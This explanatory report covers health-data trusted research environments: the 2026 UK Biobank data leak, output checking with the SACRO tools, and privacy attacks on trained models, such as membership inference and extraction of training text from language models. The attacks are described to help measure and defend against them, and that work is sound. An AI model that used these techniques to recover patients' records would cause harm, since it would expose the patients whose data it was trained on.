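Training a model like Foresight requires graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. A simple stroke score does not need them. University teams often have these chips on campus but can't use them for records that must stay inside a TRE, so they depend on whatever the operator owns or rents from a cloud company. Before applying, a team should ask which processors are available, how long the queue is, and whether the price includes storage and support. Otherwise it may get approval for a model it can't afford to train.

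A shortage of computing power can also weaken security. In 2024, UK Biobank moved researchers onto its platform, which could not support some image analysis and other heavy computing. Imaging researchers objected, and UK Biobank set up a process for exemptions from its download restriction. About 200 institutions still had exemptions when the committee reported in June 2026, so data that UK Biobank wanted to keep on its platform remained on other computers.

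AI coding assistants can send patient data out of the environment without an airlock check. An assistant built into a code editor typically sends the code around the cursor, and sometimes error messages or other open files, to a model on its supplier's servers. If a researcher has printed a few patients' rows to find a bug, those rows may go with the code. Blocking internet access prevents this but also disables the assistant.

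The team could instead use the assistant outside the environment, on invented data, and bring the finished code in through the airlock. Or the operator could install a freely available model inside the environment, if the environment has the processors to run one. Some assistants also run commands using the researcher's permissions. The log should then record which actions the assistant took, and the assistant should not be able to approve its own files for release.

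### How UK Biobank's data came to be listed for sale

UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012 and let approved teams download pseudonymised data to their own computers, which was then the usual method. From 2016 or 2017 it supplied broad datasets for exploratory work as well as data chosen for a specific question. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received downloads.

UK Biobank created the platform largely to solve a storage problem. Sequencing every participant's whole genome was going to produce petabytes of data, far too much to send out. Development began in 2020 with £20 million from Wellcome, and late that year UK Biobank gave access to four companies that had helped fund the sequencing. Other researchers got access in September 2021. The genome sequences had to stay on the platform, but researchers could still download almost everything else.

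In 2024 UK Biobank made the platform the default and marked all its own data files as non-downloadable. Researchers could still take out their results, which UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* limited to summaries such as statistics and graphs. But the software blocked only the original files, and no person or program checked whether a results file contained individual participants' records. UK Biobank relied on training and the contract to stop researchers from taking those records out.

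UK Biobank knew about this gap. In 2025 it agreed with NHS England and the government that GP records would not go on the platform until it had a system for checking outputs. It estimated that manual checks would take more than 80 full-time staff, so it spent about a year specifying an automated system and began looking for suppliers in February 2026. The staffing estimate explains why UK Biobank wanted automation, but it is a weaker reason for leaving coded hospital diagnoses on the platform in the meantime without the check it had accepted for GP records. In March, medConfidential complained in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) that safeguards "promised in theory are undermined in practice".

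On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to say that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by the Alibaba Group. UK Biobank's own monitoring had missed it. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank, from about 100 sellers. Most offered either already public statistics or help with analysis, but three appeared to offer participants' records, including one that advertised data on all 500,000 participants.

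Staff matched pseudonyms and other details in screenshots and a data sample to approved projects. They traced the first listing to the Second Xiangya Hospital, where the lead researcher said a postgraduate had used a registered colleague's login. The lead researcher at Tongji Hospital gave a similar account of a temporary employee. Neither the postgraduate nor the employee was registered on the project.

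The remaining listing is harder to explain. A screenshot contained pseudonyms that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but when the hospital obtained the seller's dataset, UK Biobank traced it to a different project, led by a hospital in Shanghai. UK Biobank believes that in all three cases someone altered participants' records and took them out through the route intended for results.

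There is some doubt about the UK government's and UK Biobank's belief that nobody bought the data. UK Biobank's contractor obtained an extract from one seller, so at least that seller could give records to an outsider. UK Biobank does not know who else may have copies, and it can't independently verify the hospitals' accounts. The report's independence is also limited, because all five committee members already held roles at UK Biobank, and the committee's secretary, the charity's general counsel, had taken part in the response. The committee did appoint an outside risk expert, who confirmed that UK Biobank might never have found the listings without the email.

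The data contained no names or addresses. They may have included month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and mental health, according to *UK* (Hallam, 2026), a news report of a minister's statement to MPs. UK Biobank says it knows of no participant in 14 years who was re-identified without their own help. In *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, published on the same day as the anonymous email, Rocher and Morley (2026) criticise the charity for playing down earlier leaks and argue that individuals are often vulnerable to re-identification. The committee found that "hard evidence" on the risk was lacking and did not settle the matter.

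UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April at the government's request. This stopped new exports but did not affect older copies. About 1,200 projects still held data downloaded under the previous rules, and roughly 700 institutions whose contracts had ended had not confirmed deleting theirs.

### Which of the Five Safes failed

UK Biobank says that it follows the Five Safes. The table compares its description of each one with what happened.

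| | UK Biobank's arrangement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | It approves only health research in the public interest | It traced the listings to approved projects, but had no means of keeping the data within them |
| Safe people | It vets all researchers | In two cases, unregistered people reportedly used a colleague's login |
| Safe data | It removes names and other identifiers | One seller still advertised coded health records on every participant |
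| Safe settings | Contracts require institutions to keep data secure; later, most work moved to the platform | The platform flagged unusual downloads only afterwards, and older copies remained elsewhere |
| Safe outputs | It reviews researchers' publications | Nobody checked files before they left |

The most serious failure was in safe outputs. In Belfast, the term means checking files before they leave. UK Biobank used it to mean reviewing publications, which happens months or years later and covers only what researchers choose to publish. It could therefore say it had something in place for all of the Five Safes, although it did not check files before they left. Borrowed logins mattered too, but a check on outgoing files could have stopped the export whoever was logged in.

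Some of what went wrong falls outside the Five Safes, which do not cover how quickly an organisation notices a leak or tells the people affected. The full board heard about the incident a week after the email. Many participants learned of it from the news, and UK Biobank did not finish sending its emails and letters until 7 May.

### What the committee recommended

The committee made nine recommendations, and the board accepted them all. Recommendation 7, which deals most directly with the cause, calls for an airlock to stop participants' records leaving the platform, with staff checking files until an automated system is ready. Recommendation 6 says UK Biobank must get researchers to delete older copies of the records and must audit some of those who say they have done so.

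Recommendation 4 is for a full review of how researchers get access, including tougher sanctions for misuse. Recommendation 5 is to create a security team to look for misuse and for exposed data online. The team should also help with a more common kind of leak, in which researchers accidentally include participants' data when they publish analysis code on GitHub. Recommendation 3 is for an outside review of UK Biobank's own systems, although hacking played no part in the incident.

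The other four recommendations concern how UK Biobank judges risk and responds to incidents. A board committee must hear of any incident within 24 hours (recommendation 1), and UK Biobank must be able to contact all participants on the same day (recommendation 2). It will commission research with other organisations on re-identification, taking account of newer AI models (recommendation 8), and the board will reconsider how much risk it is willing to accept (recommendation 9).

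UK Biobank had announced the end of downloads in 2024, and the people in this incident took data from the platform itself, which still had no airlock. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre nevertheless called the end of downloads the most important change, because the old system "was built on trust".

### Whether the platform has reopened

UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform back in early May, with a strict limit on the size of files they could take out. It later replaced that timetable with a phased reopening from September, set out in *UKB-RAP*, a message from its chief executive (Collins, 2026). At first, researchers would be able to work on the platform but not download any results. Staff would begin checking a limited number of files later in 2026, and an automated system would follow by early 2027. The committee estimated that the automated system would arrive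 slightly later, between April and June 2027.

The new plan differs from the committee's report, which said the platform would stay closed until output checking was in place. It offers similar protection more simply, because no files can leave and so none need checking. It is less useful to AI developers, who could train a model on the platform but could not take out even a table of its error rates.

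The reopening promised for September did not happen. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* gives three conditions for reopening: outside experts must confirm that the platform is secure, the bodies that supply health records must be satisfied, and each project and institution must have met its obligations, including deleting old data. *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet Caixin, reports that Collins said on 22 October that an independent security company had confirmed the platform's security. UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the suppliers of health records at that time.

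The most recent sign of progress is the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), a notice for an event on 16 December. It mentions a "staged reopening" and says the meeting will cover what researchers can take off the platform, but does not say whether anyone has regained access. As of early December 2026, there is no clear public confirmation that researchers are back at work or that manual checks have begun. UK Biobank aims to accept applications again in late 2026, according to its page for new applicants.

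The Information Commissioner's Office does not appear to have published a decision either. UK Biobank notified it on 17 April and answered its questions by 5 May. On 29 April the ICO's criminal investigators opened a separate inquiry into whether someone outside UK Biobank had committed an offence under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which covers unlawfully obtaining or disclosing personal data.

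The Department of Health and Social Care has published new guidance, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), which is based on the Five Safes, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* (2026). UK Biobank already claimed to follow that framework, so the guidance will help only if it specifies what each of the five requires in practice, including a check on files before they leave the environment.

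### The case for easy access

UK Biobank's leaders have long argued that wide access makes the resource valuable, and several of them co-wrote *The advantages of UK Biobank's open access strategy for health research* (Conroy, Sellors and colleagues, 2019). Rocher and Morley, though critical of the charity's record on privacy, report that more than 22,000 researchers in 60 countries have used the data and contributed to over 18,000 papers. Participants consented when they joined to health research in the public interest by universities and companies anywhere in the world, so a rule that kept out most of those researchers would waste some of what the volunteers gave.

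The closure stopped researchers' analyses partway through, and they told UK Biobank about missed or threatened thesis deadlines, conference submissions and funding milestones. UK Biobank later extended every project by six months. By 22 May, only 158 participants had confirmed that they were withdrawing, or about 1 in 2,700 of those it could contact. People can lose trust in a study without leaving it, so the low number of withdrawals does not necessarily mean that participants cared less about the leak than the government did.

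The committee accepted that restricting access makes the data less useful and that any access involves some risk. It said UK Biobank should have "minimal tolerance" for risks to data security, but did not calculate how much research or how many leaks this would prevent.

The committee's position is easier to defend on checking files than on limiting who may apply. An airlock delays researchers in Manchester and Changsha equally, and both can still do their work. Excluding whole countries would stop many honest projects and would not have prevented every known breach. For example, the minister told MPs that UK Biobank had also suspended Yale University's access over a data breach.

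Even a good airlock can't guarantee that researchers will behave well. *UK Biobank breach prompts the field of genomics to rethink open science* (*Nature*, 2026) warns that remote analysis cannot fully prevent misuse by authorised users. It calls for real-time checks on data use, backed by legal accountability and proportionate sanctions. UK Biobank can ban a hospital from its platform within hours, but it depends on that hospital to report what happened and delete the copied data.

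## Checking tables and statistics before they leave

The stroke team will want to take tables out of the environment long before it has a finished model. It may need to show colleagues how many patients it studied, how many had a stroke at each age, and how often an early version of the model was right. UK Biobank let results files leave its platform unchecked, but Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed 22 people who all said their environments had written instructions for checking exports by hand.

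### From request to release

At OpenSAFELY, researchers look at their results on a secure server and remove anything risky. They then fill in a form describing each file and the protections they have applied. Two checkers review the files independently and mark each one as approved, approved subject to change, or rejected. They reject output that may not be released at all, such as figures for individual GP practices that break the platform's rules. If a file needs changes, the researcher makes them and submits a new form. Once both checkers are satisfied, a checker releases the file.

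OpenSAFELY's output checkers are researchers who use the platform themselves, according to the Bennett Institute's *The Opensafely Output Checking Service* (2023). They take a course developed by a team at the University of the West of England, then pass an assessment made up of sample requests and an essay-style question.

Checkers see the results but not the patient records behind them, so researchers have to supply the counts underlying each average, percentage or graph. NHS England's guidance for its secure data environment, *Output your results*, also asks for these counts but tells researchers to keep them out of the file that will leave the environment.

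Many requests fail because the checker can't tell what a file contains. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* attributes about 25% of rejections to poor explanations and 10% to missing underlying data. Unrounded counts cause about 30%, and small counts that researchers failed to remove cause about 20%.

### How a table can reveal a patient

*The SACRO guide to statistical output checking* (Ritchie, 2023) explains why the textbook minimum for any count is three patients. A count of one may describe someone a neighbour could recognise. With a count of two, either patient could subtract their own details and learn about the other. With three, two patients would have to pool what they know to learn about the third.

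A total can reveal information about one patient even when the count is well above this minimum. Suppose 12 patients with a rare disease spent a total of 322 days in hospital, one staying for 300 days and the others for two days each. Anyone who knows that one patient was far sicker than the rest can estimate that patient's stay from the total. This problem is called dominance. A common test rejects any total in which the two largest contributions make up 90% or more, and here they make up 94%. A checker who sees only the count and the total cannot detect the problem. However, Ritchie notes that an outsider would need to know a great deal to exploit it.

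A table can also disclose information about people in a large group if they all have the same result. If a table shows that all 300 men who attended a clinic tested positive for an infection, anyone who knows that a man attended can learn his result. This is called class disclosure, and a minimum count does not prevent it. A zero can reveal just as much, but checkers can ignore a zero that any reader would expect. Ritchie gives the example of a table showing that no patient aged 80 or over has a living parent.

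Differencing is harder to check for, because it involves subtracting one harmless table from another. Suppose the stroke team reports that 47 patients aged 60 and over at a group of GP practices have an irregular heartbeat. A later table from the same records shows that 46 patients aged 61 and over have it. Both counts are well above any usual minimum, but together they show that one patient aged 60 has the condition. If both tables also list how many patients take each drug, subtraction reveals which drugs that patient takes.

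| Patients with the condition | Exact count | Rounded to the nearest five |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60 and over | 47 | 45 |
| Aged 61 and over | 46 | 45 |
| Difference | 1 | 0 |

Rounding to the nearest five can hide a single patient when two counts differ only by the patients aged 60. If both counts appear as 45, a reader knows only that each true count lies between 43 and 47, so there could be zero to four patients aged 60. Rounding protects less well when the two counts round to different multiples of five. Counts of 48 and 47 become 50 and 45, which shows that at least one patient is aged 60, though there could be as many as nine.

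Percentages can undo the protection that rounding gives. If the practices have 250 patients aged 60 and over, 47 of them is 18.8%, and anyone can convert that back to 47. Researchers should calculate the percentage from the rounded count of 45, which gives 18%. OpenSAFELY says researchers commonly forget to do this.

It is unclear how often anyone could use differencing against real research results. Ritchie found very little evidence either way, and thinks the risk lies mainly within a single project, because separate teams tend to divide up the data differently. OpenSAFELY is more cautious, and in September 2023 it began requiring researchers to round all counts because the growing number of projects made overlapping results harder to check (*Updated disclosure control guidance*, 2023).

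### Suppression, rounding and thresholds

Suppression replaces a small count with a blank or a symbol. It works only if nobody can recover the number from the rest of the table. In an example from OpenSAFELY's *Applying statistical disclosure control*, three age groups have 10, 15 and 25 patients with heart disease. The table hides the count for a fourth group but gives a total of 51, so the hidden count must be 1.

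The researcher can fix this by changing the total to 50, which leaves out the hidden patient. Another option is secondary suppression, hiding a second cell to protect the first. If the researcher also hid the 10, readers would know only that the two missing counts add up to 11. This keeps the total accurate but removes a number that was safe to publish. Ritchie generally advises against secondary suppression. Merging categories, such as two neighbouring age bands, is often better because researchers are then more likely to use the same bands in every table.

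Most environments set their minimum count above three, mainly to make differencing harder. Ten is popular partly out of habit. *10 is the safest number that there's ever been*, a paper on how organisations choose thresholds, describes a test on random data at the ONS in the early 2000s. The results, now lost, suggested that opportunities for differencing fall quickly once the minimum rises above five or six. Ten seemed very safe by comparison, and it was easy to remember. Organisations also favour it because so many others already use it.

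The table includes the rules of HIC (the Dundee safe haven) and those in UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)*, which apply to linked records from long-term studies.

| Environment | Smallest count normally released | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSAFELY | 8 | Round to the nearest five; zeros usually allowed |
| NHS England's SDE | 10 | Round to the nearest five; show hidden counts as 0 or an asterisk |
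| UK LLC | 10 | No zeros |
| HIC | 5 | Suppress, round or merge categories |

OpenSAFELY used to hide counts of five or fewer and round the rest to the nearest five. A published 5 could then only mean 6 or 7, so OpenSAFELY now hides counts of seven or fewer. The smallest rounded count a reader now sees is 10, which could be anything from 8 to 12.

Rounding can distort results that depend on small changes, such as survival curves, which show how many patients are still alive after each month. For these, OpenSAFELY suggests changing counts from 1 to 6 into 3 and counts from 7 to 12 into 9, and leaving zero unchanged. Researchers should label the rounded column clearly, or a checker may mistake a 3 for a real count.

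NHS England combines suppression and rounding in what the ONS calls the "10-5 rule". The ONS has also used cell key perturbation, which adds a small random amount to each count. Ritchie explains that the method always adds the same amount for the same group of people, so nobody can find the true count by requesting the table repeatedly.

All these methods can remove results that AI developers need. Suppose the stroke model missed six of the 40 strokes in a small ethnic group. All the environments in the table except HIC would hide the number missed. The team could merge the group with a larger one, but the results would no longer show whether the model worked less well for these patients.

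### Fixed rules or a checker's judgement

A fixed rule with a minimum count of ten would block a count of nine in every case, but under principles-based checking the minimum is only a starting point. Researchers can ask for an exception if the output reveals nothing confidential about anyone, the detail matters to their study, and they rarely make such requests. The checker can also ask for more protection, such as a higher minimum for an especially sensitive condition.

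Suppose four patients across England had a serious reaction to a new stroke drug. A fixed rule against releasing small counts would hide the number. A checker might release it, because doctors need to know about the reaction and readers would struggle to identify the patients. Releasing the same count for one small town would be much riskier.

Fixed rules are quick to apply, require little staff training and treat every researcher alike. But they block some harmless results, and a rule that covers only small counts would let through the 300 positive tests. Principles-based checking can deal with both problems, but it needs experienced staff and time for discussion, and two checkers may reach different decisions.

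Ritchie, who favours the principles-based approach, argues that it lets an environment set a strict minimum without losing important findings, because researchers can always ask for an exception. Most requests would not need one. Ritchie estimates that about 90% of requests are routine, 9% need some human judgement and 1% involve a new kind of statistic.

Many environments combine the two approaches. OpenSAFELY describes its checking as principles-based in the Bennett Institute's *‘Safe Outputs’ and Statistical Disclosure Control in OpenSAFELY* (2023). But its guidance says that its current rules are designed to reduce the need for judgement, and that it will not tolerate repeated requests for exceptions. NHS England rejects outputs that break its rules, except for some high-level summaries that researchers can justify. HIC starts with simple rules and passes harder cases to technical staff.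 Ritchie warns that fixed rules with improvised exceptions can combine the drawbacks of both approaches, because decisions are slow and researchers cannot predict them.

### How long checking takes

*Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (Bennett Institute, 2023) reports that, of 75 reviews timed by checkers, about 55% took less than ten minutes and about 95% took less than half an hour. The median request contained five files. OpenSAFELY received 447 requests between July 2021 and October 2022, and the monthly number rose from fewer than 10 to more than 40.

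Researchers wait much longer than that, mostly because requests queue. OpenSAFELY's checkers replied to 49% of requests within two days and 91% within seven. These figures cover only the time to a reply, so anyone who had to correct a file waited longer for its release. OpenSAFELY now aims to reply within five working days.

NHS England says it reviews requests within three working days, but asks researchers to submit no more than ten outputs a day. In 2023, Smith, Albashir and colleagues reported in *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)* that checks could take more than ten days at some busier TREs, and typically longer for machine learning outputs.

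### What ACRO and SACRO can check

SACRO, a set of free tools developed by UWE and several TREs, automates part of the checker's work. Researchers use one of the tools, ACRO, while they analyse the data. They put "acro" in front of their usual Python, R or Stata command for making a table, and ACRO makes the table and tests each cell.

By default, ACRO flags counts below ten and totals that one or two people dominate. It also blocks the highest and lowest values within a subgroup, since these may belong to a single patient. For a regression, a statistical model that gives each factor a weight, it checks that there are at least ten more observations than weights. Otherwise the model might reproduce individual patients' values almost exactly.

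ACRO shows the researcher which cells failed and why. The researcher can then hide them, redesign the table or ask for an exception. When the researcher finishes, ACRO produces a report for the checker, who opens it in a separate program, the SACRO Viewer. The viewer highlights the problem cells in red, displays the researcher's comments and records the checker's decision.

A pass means only that an output has met these minimum tests. ACRO does not compare tables, so it would pass both the 47 and the 46 in the irregular heartbeat example. Smith and colleagues call differencing a major headache for all TREs, with no satisfactory solution. An automatic check would need detailed records of every earlier release and of the data behind it.

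A person must also judge whether an exception is justified. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, by Preen, Albashir and colleagues, demonstrates the exception command with the reason "Trust me, I'm a professor!", which ACRO records without flagging it.

Staff at the Grampian safe haven tested SACRO on files from past projects that human checkers had already reviewed. They concluded that it was as accurate as a human checker, but their account in Smith and colleagues' report omits the number of files tested and any errors found, so the result is encouraging but hard to apply to other environments. The staff found the viewer simple to use. They had to install the software in a separate environment because their main one restricted Python, and they wanted it to support more types of analysis in R.

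Preen and colleagues list Scotland's national safe haven, CPRD and SAIL among the organisations deploying SACRO. SACRO's developers intend it to assist checkers, not replace them. None of the people Kavianpour and colleagues interviewed for their 2022 study thought software could yet replace a human checker.

### When a checker cannot read the file

These methods work because a checker can connect each number to the people it describes. If a cell shows that eight women in their thirties had a stroke, the checker can judge whether anyone could recognise them. The methods also assume that researchers are honest. Ritchie says that output checking is meant to catch mistakes and probably cannot detect someone who deliberately falsifies results to take data out.

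A plot is often a table in another form, so a checker can ask for the counts behind a bar chart and apply the usual minimum. A scatter plot is harder to assess because each point may be one patient. The file format also matters, because an SVG image contains the exact values it displays, even if nobody could read them from the picture. Under guidance from Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service (2026), graphs must be flat files with no embedded data. Where possible, researchers should have the counts cleared first and then draw the graph outside the environment. NHS England's list of permitted formats includes PNG and JPEG but not SVG. AI developers often want to publish the curve used to calculate a model's AUROC. Ritchie's guide had not yet classified these curves in 2023, so it treated them as unsafe.

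Large logs are hard to check because they mix results with warnings and technical messages. OpenSAFELY used to release them, but it now expects researchers to read them inside the environment and save any results in separate files. Code can contain patient data as well. NHS England's *Safe outputs* gives the example of a database query that specifies an age, gender, ethnicity and small area, followed by the comment "# 3 people". A checker would understand that line but could easily miss it in a long file.

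Synthetic data are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones. A minimum count doesn't help staff check them, because each row is supposed to look like one person. The checker also can't tell by reading a row whether the program invented it or nearly copied a real patient's record, so staff would have to compare the file with the original data. Kavianpour and colleagues suggested using software to compare exports with the original records, but none of the TREs in their study did this routinely. A search for exact matches would still miss a copied record with one or two changed values.

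Some models are easy to check. If the stroke model is a regression with 20 weights, each weight belongs to a named factor, such as blood pressure. Ritchie classes such weights as safe if the model is fitted to enough observations and is not a table of averages in another form.

The same test makes little sense for Foresight, because the result depends on what counts as an observation. The model has 243 million weights, far more than the number of patients, so it fails if each patient is one observation. It passes easily if each medical event is one, because there are billions of events. Neither result shows whether the model has memorised someone's medical history.

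In *How can we be sure that machine learning models don't inadvertently breach privacy?* (2023), Ritchie asks how much it matters that a model contains unique combinations of weights. A large model has so many weights that some combinations are almost certainly unique, but that does not mean anyone could identify a patient from them. Blocking every unique combination could make the model much less useful, while ignoring them all could disclose patient data.

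Of the 22 people in Kavianpour and colleagues' study, five said their TREs allowed researchers to export AI models, eight said theirs prohibited it, and five said theirs would consider it. Slides from Safe Researcher Training (2025) still describe disclosure control for AI as a developing area and tell researchers to work with the support team. Support staff cannot judge a large model by reading its weights, so they have to test how it behaves. One way is to run simulated attacks on it with SACRO-ML, a related set of tools.

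## Measuring what a trained model reveals about patients

A trained model can expose patients because its file contains their records, or because its weights fit particular people too closely. Someone who knows what to look for can find stored records by examining the file. Memorised information is harder to find, so researchers attack the model themselves by querying it to see what they can learn about the patients in its training data.

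### How patient information stays in a model

Suppose the stroke team chose a nearest-neighbour model. To estimate a new patient's risk, the model finds the most similar patients in the training data, perhaps 20 of them, and counts how many had a stroke. The model has to store the training records to do this, so anyone who receives the model receives the records too. A support vector machine draws a boundary between patients who had a stroke and those who did not, and it stores the records on or near that boundary.

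*Machine learning models in trusted research environments* warns that researchers may not realise that saved model files can contain patient data, and that output checkers cannot always tell the data from the weights. Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues (2023) note in *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* that the files can also hold variable names and the state of the training process, which developers keep so that they can resume training later.

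Neural networks can memorise patient records, although they do not normally store them. If thousands of patients with high blood pressure have strokes, the weights reflect a general pattern. If only one patient has a rare blood disorder and a stroke at 29, training can reduce the model's error by fitting the weights to that one case. A model that has done this too often overfits, meaning it predicts well for patients in the training data but poorly for everyone else. Developers can detect overfitting by testing the model on patients they left out of the training data.

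Good results on those patients do not rule out memorisation. According to the review *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, language models can memorise text without overfitting, and they memorise rare sequences far more often than common ones. Some memorisation may be useful. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, cite theoretical work suggesting that a model has to fit unusual records to predict well for unusual patients. They think a trade-off between privacy and accuracy is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. The Foresight team wanted records from the whole population partly to help patients with rare diseases, who may also be the easiest to expose.

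### Four kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker tries to learn | Health example | Access it usually assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a person's record was in the training data | Finding out that a neighbour was in a cancer dataset | The neighbour's record, or part of it, and the model's predictions |
| Attribute inference | An unknown fact about a person, using known facts | Working out a colleague's HIV status from age, medicines and test results | Most of the colleague's record and the model's predictions |
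| Reconstruction | All or part of a training record | Recreating a scan, or a stretch of someone's medical history | The weights, or the model's predictions and part of the record |
| Extraction of training text | Passages from the training documents | Getting a language model to repeat a sentence from a GP's note | The ability to send prompts, often with some facts about the patient |

An attacker's access also depends on how people use the model. GRAIMATTER's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022), a public summary of a project on releasing models from TREs, distinguishes black-box from white-box attacks. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the answers, as a doctor using a web page would. A white-box attacker also knows how the developers set up the model. Someone who downloads the whole model file can also examine the weights.

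Membership inference works because models are often slightly more confident about records they were trained on. Suppose the stroke model gives a woman who had a stroke a 92% risk, while similar models trained without her record give her about 70%. The difference suggests that her record was in the training data. This is weak evidence on its own because the models may differ for other reasons, so attackers use statistical tests to judge how unusual the difference is.

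In attribute inference, the attacker fills in the missing fact with each possible value and sees which one makes the model most confident. The guess can be correct even if the model has memorised no one, because a good model should link some medicines with some diseases. SACRO-ML therefore compares the attack's success rate on training patients with its rate on other patients. If the attack correctly completes 12% of training records and 10% of the others, the ratio is 1.2, and anything above 1 counts as a leak. A correct guess can harm a patient in either group, but only the extra correct guesses among training patients come from having their records in the training data.

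Reconstruction rarely gives an exact copy, and nobody has settled how close a copy must be to count as disclosure. *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* gives the example of an unusual tumour that staff who treated the patient might recognise from an imperfect copy of the scan.

### Why an average can hide an exposed patient

Researchers often measure an attack's success by its AUROC, which here is the chance that it scores a random training patient higher than a random person outside the training data. Suppose an attack always identifies 10 of 10,000 training patients and guesses at random for the rest. Its AUROC is 0.5005, almost the same as guessing for everyone, even though those ten patients have no protection from it.

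This fits poorly with how TREs judge other outputs. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) points out that TRE staff assess the disclosure risk of each cell in a table. They would not release a table that identified one patient, even if its cells were safe on average.

The attack's true positive rate and false positive rate are more useful measures. The first is the share of training patients the attack correctly flags, and the second is the share of other people it wrongly flags. Researchers look at the true positive rate when the false positive rate is very low, because an attacker can do more harm by being nearly certain about a few people than by being slightly better than chance about everyone.

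Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data. If the attack has a true positive rate of 1%, it correctly flags 10 of those 1,000.

| | False positive rate of 0.1% | False positive rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Other people flagged, out of 99,000 | 99 | About 10 |
| Chance that a flagged person was in the training data | 10 in 109, or about 9% | 10 in 20, or about 50% |

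Before the attack, anyone on the list had a 1% chance of being in the data. A flag raises that to 9% or 50%, depending on the false positive rate. Each version misses 990 of the 1,000 training patients, so someone who is not flagged may still be in the data.

The result also depends on what share of the people on the list are training patients. Laboratory tests of such attacks often use equal numbers of training patients and other people. With 50,000 of each, the attack with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag 500 training patients and 50 others, so a flag would be right about 91% of the time, compared with 9% on the first list. Interpreting a laboratory result therefore requires an estimate of how many of the people a real attacker might suspect would actually be in the data.

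A low false positive rate only partly solves the problem with averages. Knolle and colleagues found that, even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, results pooled across all records could still hide badly exposed patients. They want researchers to report the risk for each patient.

### What it means to be in the data

Knowing that someone's record was in a model's training data reveals their diagnosis if everyone in that data has the same disease. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a published model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well cancer immunotherapy will work. Anyone who learns that a person's record was used to train it also learns that the person has had cancer. A model trained at a single HIV clinic would carry the same risk, even if it did not predict HIV.

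By contrast, an attack that reveals only that someone is a UK citizen poses little risk, Moritz Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. Foresight is close to that case, because an attacker could assume its training data included almost anyone in England. Finding that someone was missing might suggest they had opted out, but it would not reveal an illness.

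The size of the dataset does not protect patients from other attacks, and may make them easier. GRAIMATTER concentrated on membership inference partly because an attacker usually has to establish that someone is in the data before inferring anything else about them. If a model is trained on the whole population's records, the attacker can skip that step. Attribute inference is then the more serious concern, along with extraction if the model was trained on doctors' notes.

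### Tests on diagnostic models

The GRAIMATTER researchers, led from the University of Dundee, trained common types of model and then attacked them. They considered a researcher who leaves patient data in a model by mistake, one who hides it there on purpose, and an outsider who attacks the model after its release. A longer report with the same title, from the research programme DARE UK (2022), includes case studies on whether an attacker could learn that a famous person had had cancer and on the weaknesses of a model that stores hospital records.

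The researchers could measure the risk, but found that the line between safe and unsafe scores varied with the dataset and the type of model. Staff would need several tests and an expert to interpret them. GRAIMATTER says the eight-month project only "scratched the surface", and it left images and genetic data largely to later work. It mainly showed TREs how to test a model, and its results do not give a general rate at which health models leak.

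Knolle and colleagues measured the risk to individual patients much more directly. They used seven medical datasets, including chest X-rays, mammograms, heart traces and emergency department records. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. Every record was therefore in the training data of about half the models, which let the researchers compare the models' confidence with and without it. They scored each patient by their most exposed record, because an attacker needs to recognise only one.

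In every dataset, the attack did about as well as guessing on average but worked almost perfectly on a small number of patients. The researchers had taken steps to prevent overfitting, and their models performed nearly as well at diagnosis as published ones, so poor training does not explain the result.

The number of exposed patients rose sharply with more powerful models. On a set of skin images, the researchers counted patients with an AUROC of at least 0.95. There were none with the smallest network, 1 in 10,000 with a larger one and 1 in 1,000 with a different, bigger design. The figure rose to 1 in 10 when they gave that design sharper images, so the largest increase did not come simply from adding weights. The sharper images also improved the model's diagnoses, so developers would have had a good reason to use them.

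Small groups were often at greater risk. Among the most exposed 1% of emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, appeared more than twice as often as in the whole dataset. Black patients appeared 31% more often. Mammograms with findings that might be cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the researchers had trained the mammogram models only to judge breast density. A TRE that checks only the average risk could therefore miss a risk that falls mainly on small groups of patients.

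### Tests on models that predict medical histories

Models like Foresight are harder to test for memorisation because they are supposed to continue a patient's history correctly. If a model predicts diabetes after a series of high blood sugar results, it may have learned a general medical pattern or it may be repeating one patient's record.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested EHRMamba2, which generates patient histories from coded events. The model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a public dataset of American hospital records. The researchers gave it different amounts of a patient's history, removing any codes that directly revealed the condition they were looking for. They measured how well the generated histories identified patients with three kinds of sensitive diagnosis.

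| What the model received | Infectious disease (AUROC) | Substance abuse (AUROC) | Mental health (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| First 10 codes | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| First 50 codes | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

Given only a patient's age, the model never generated a sensitive diagnosis often enough for the researchers to flag the patient. With 50 codes, they flagged 202 patients for a mental health condition. About 72% of those flags were correct, but they identified only 11% of the patients who had such a condition.

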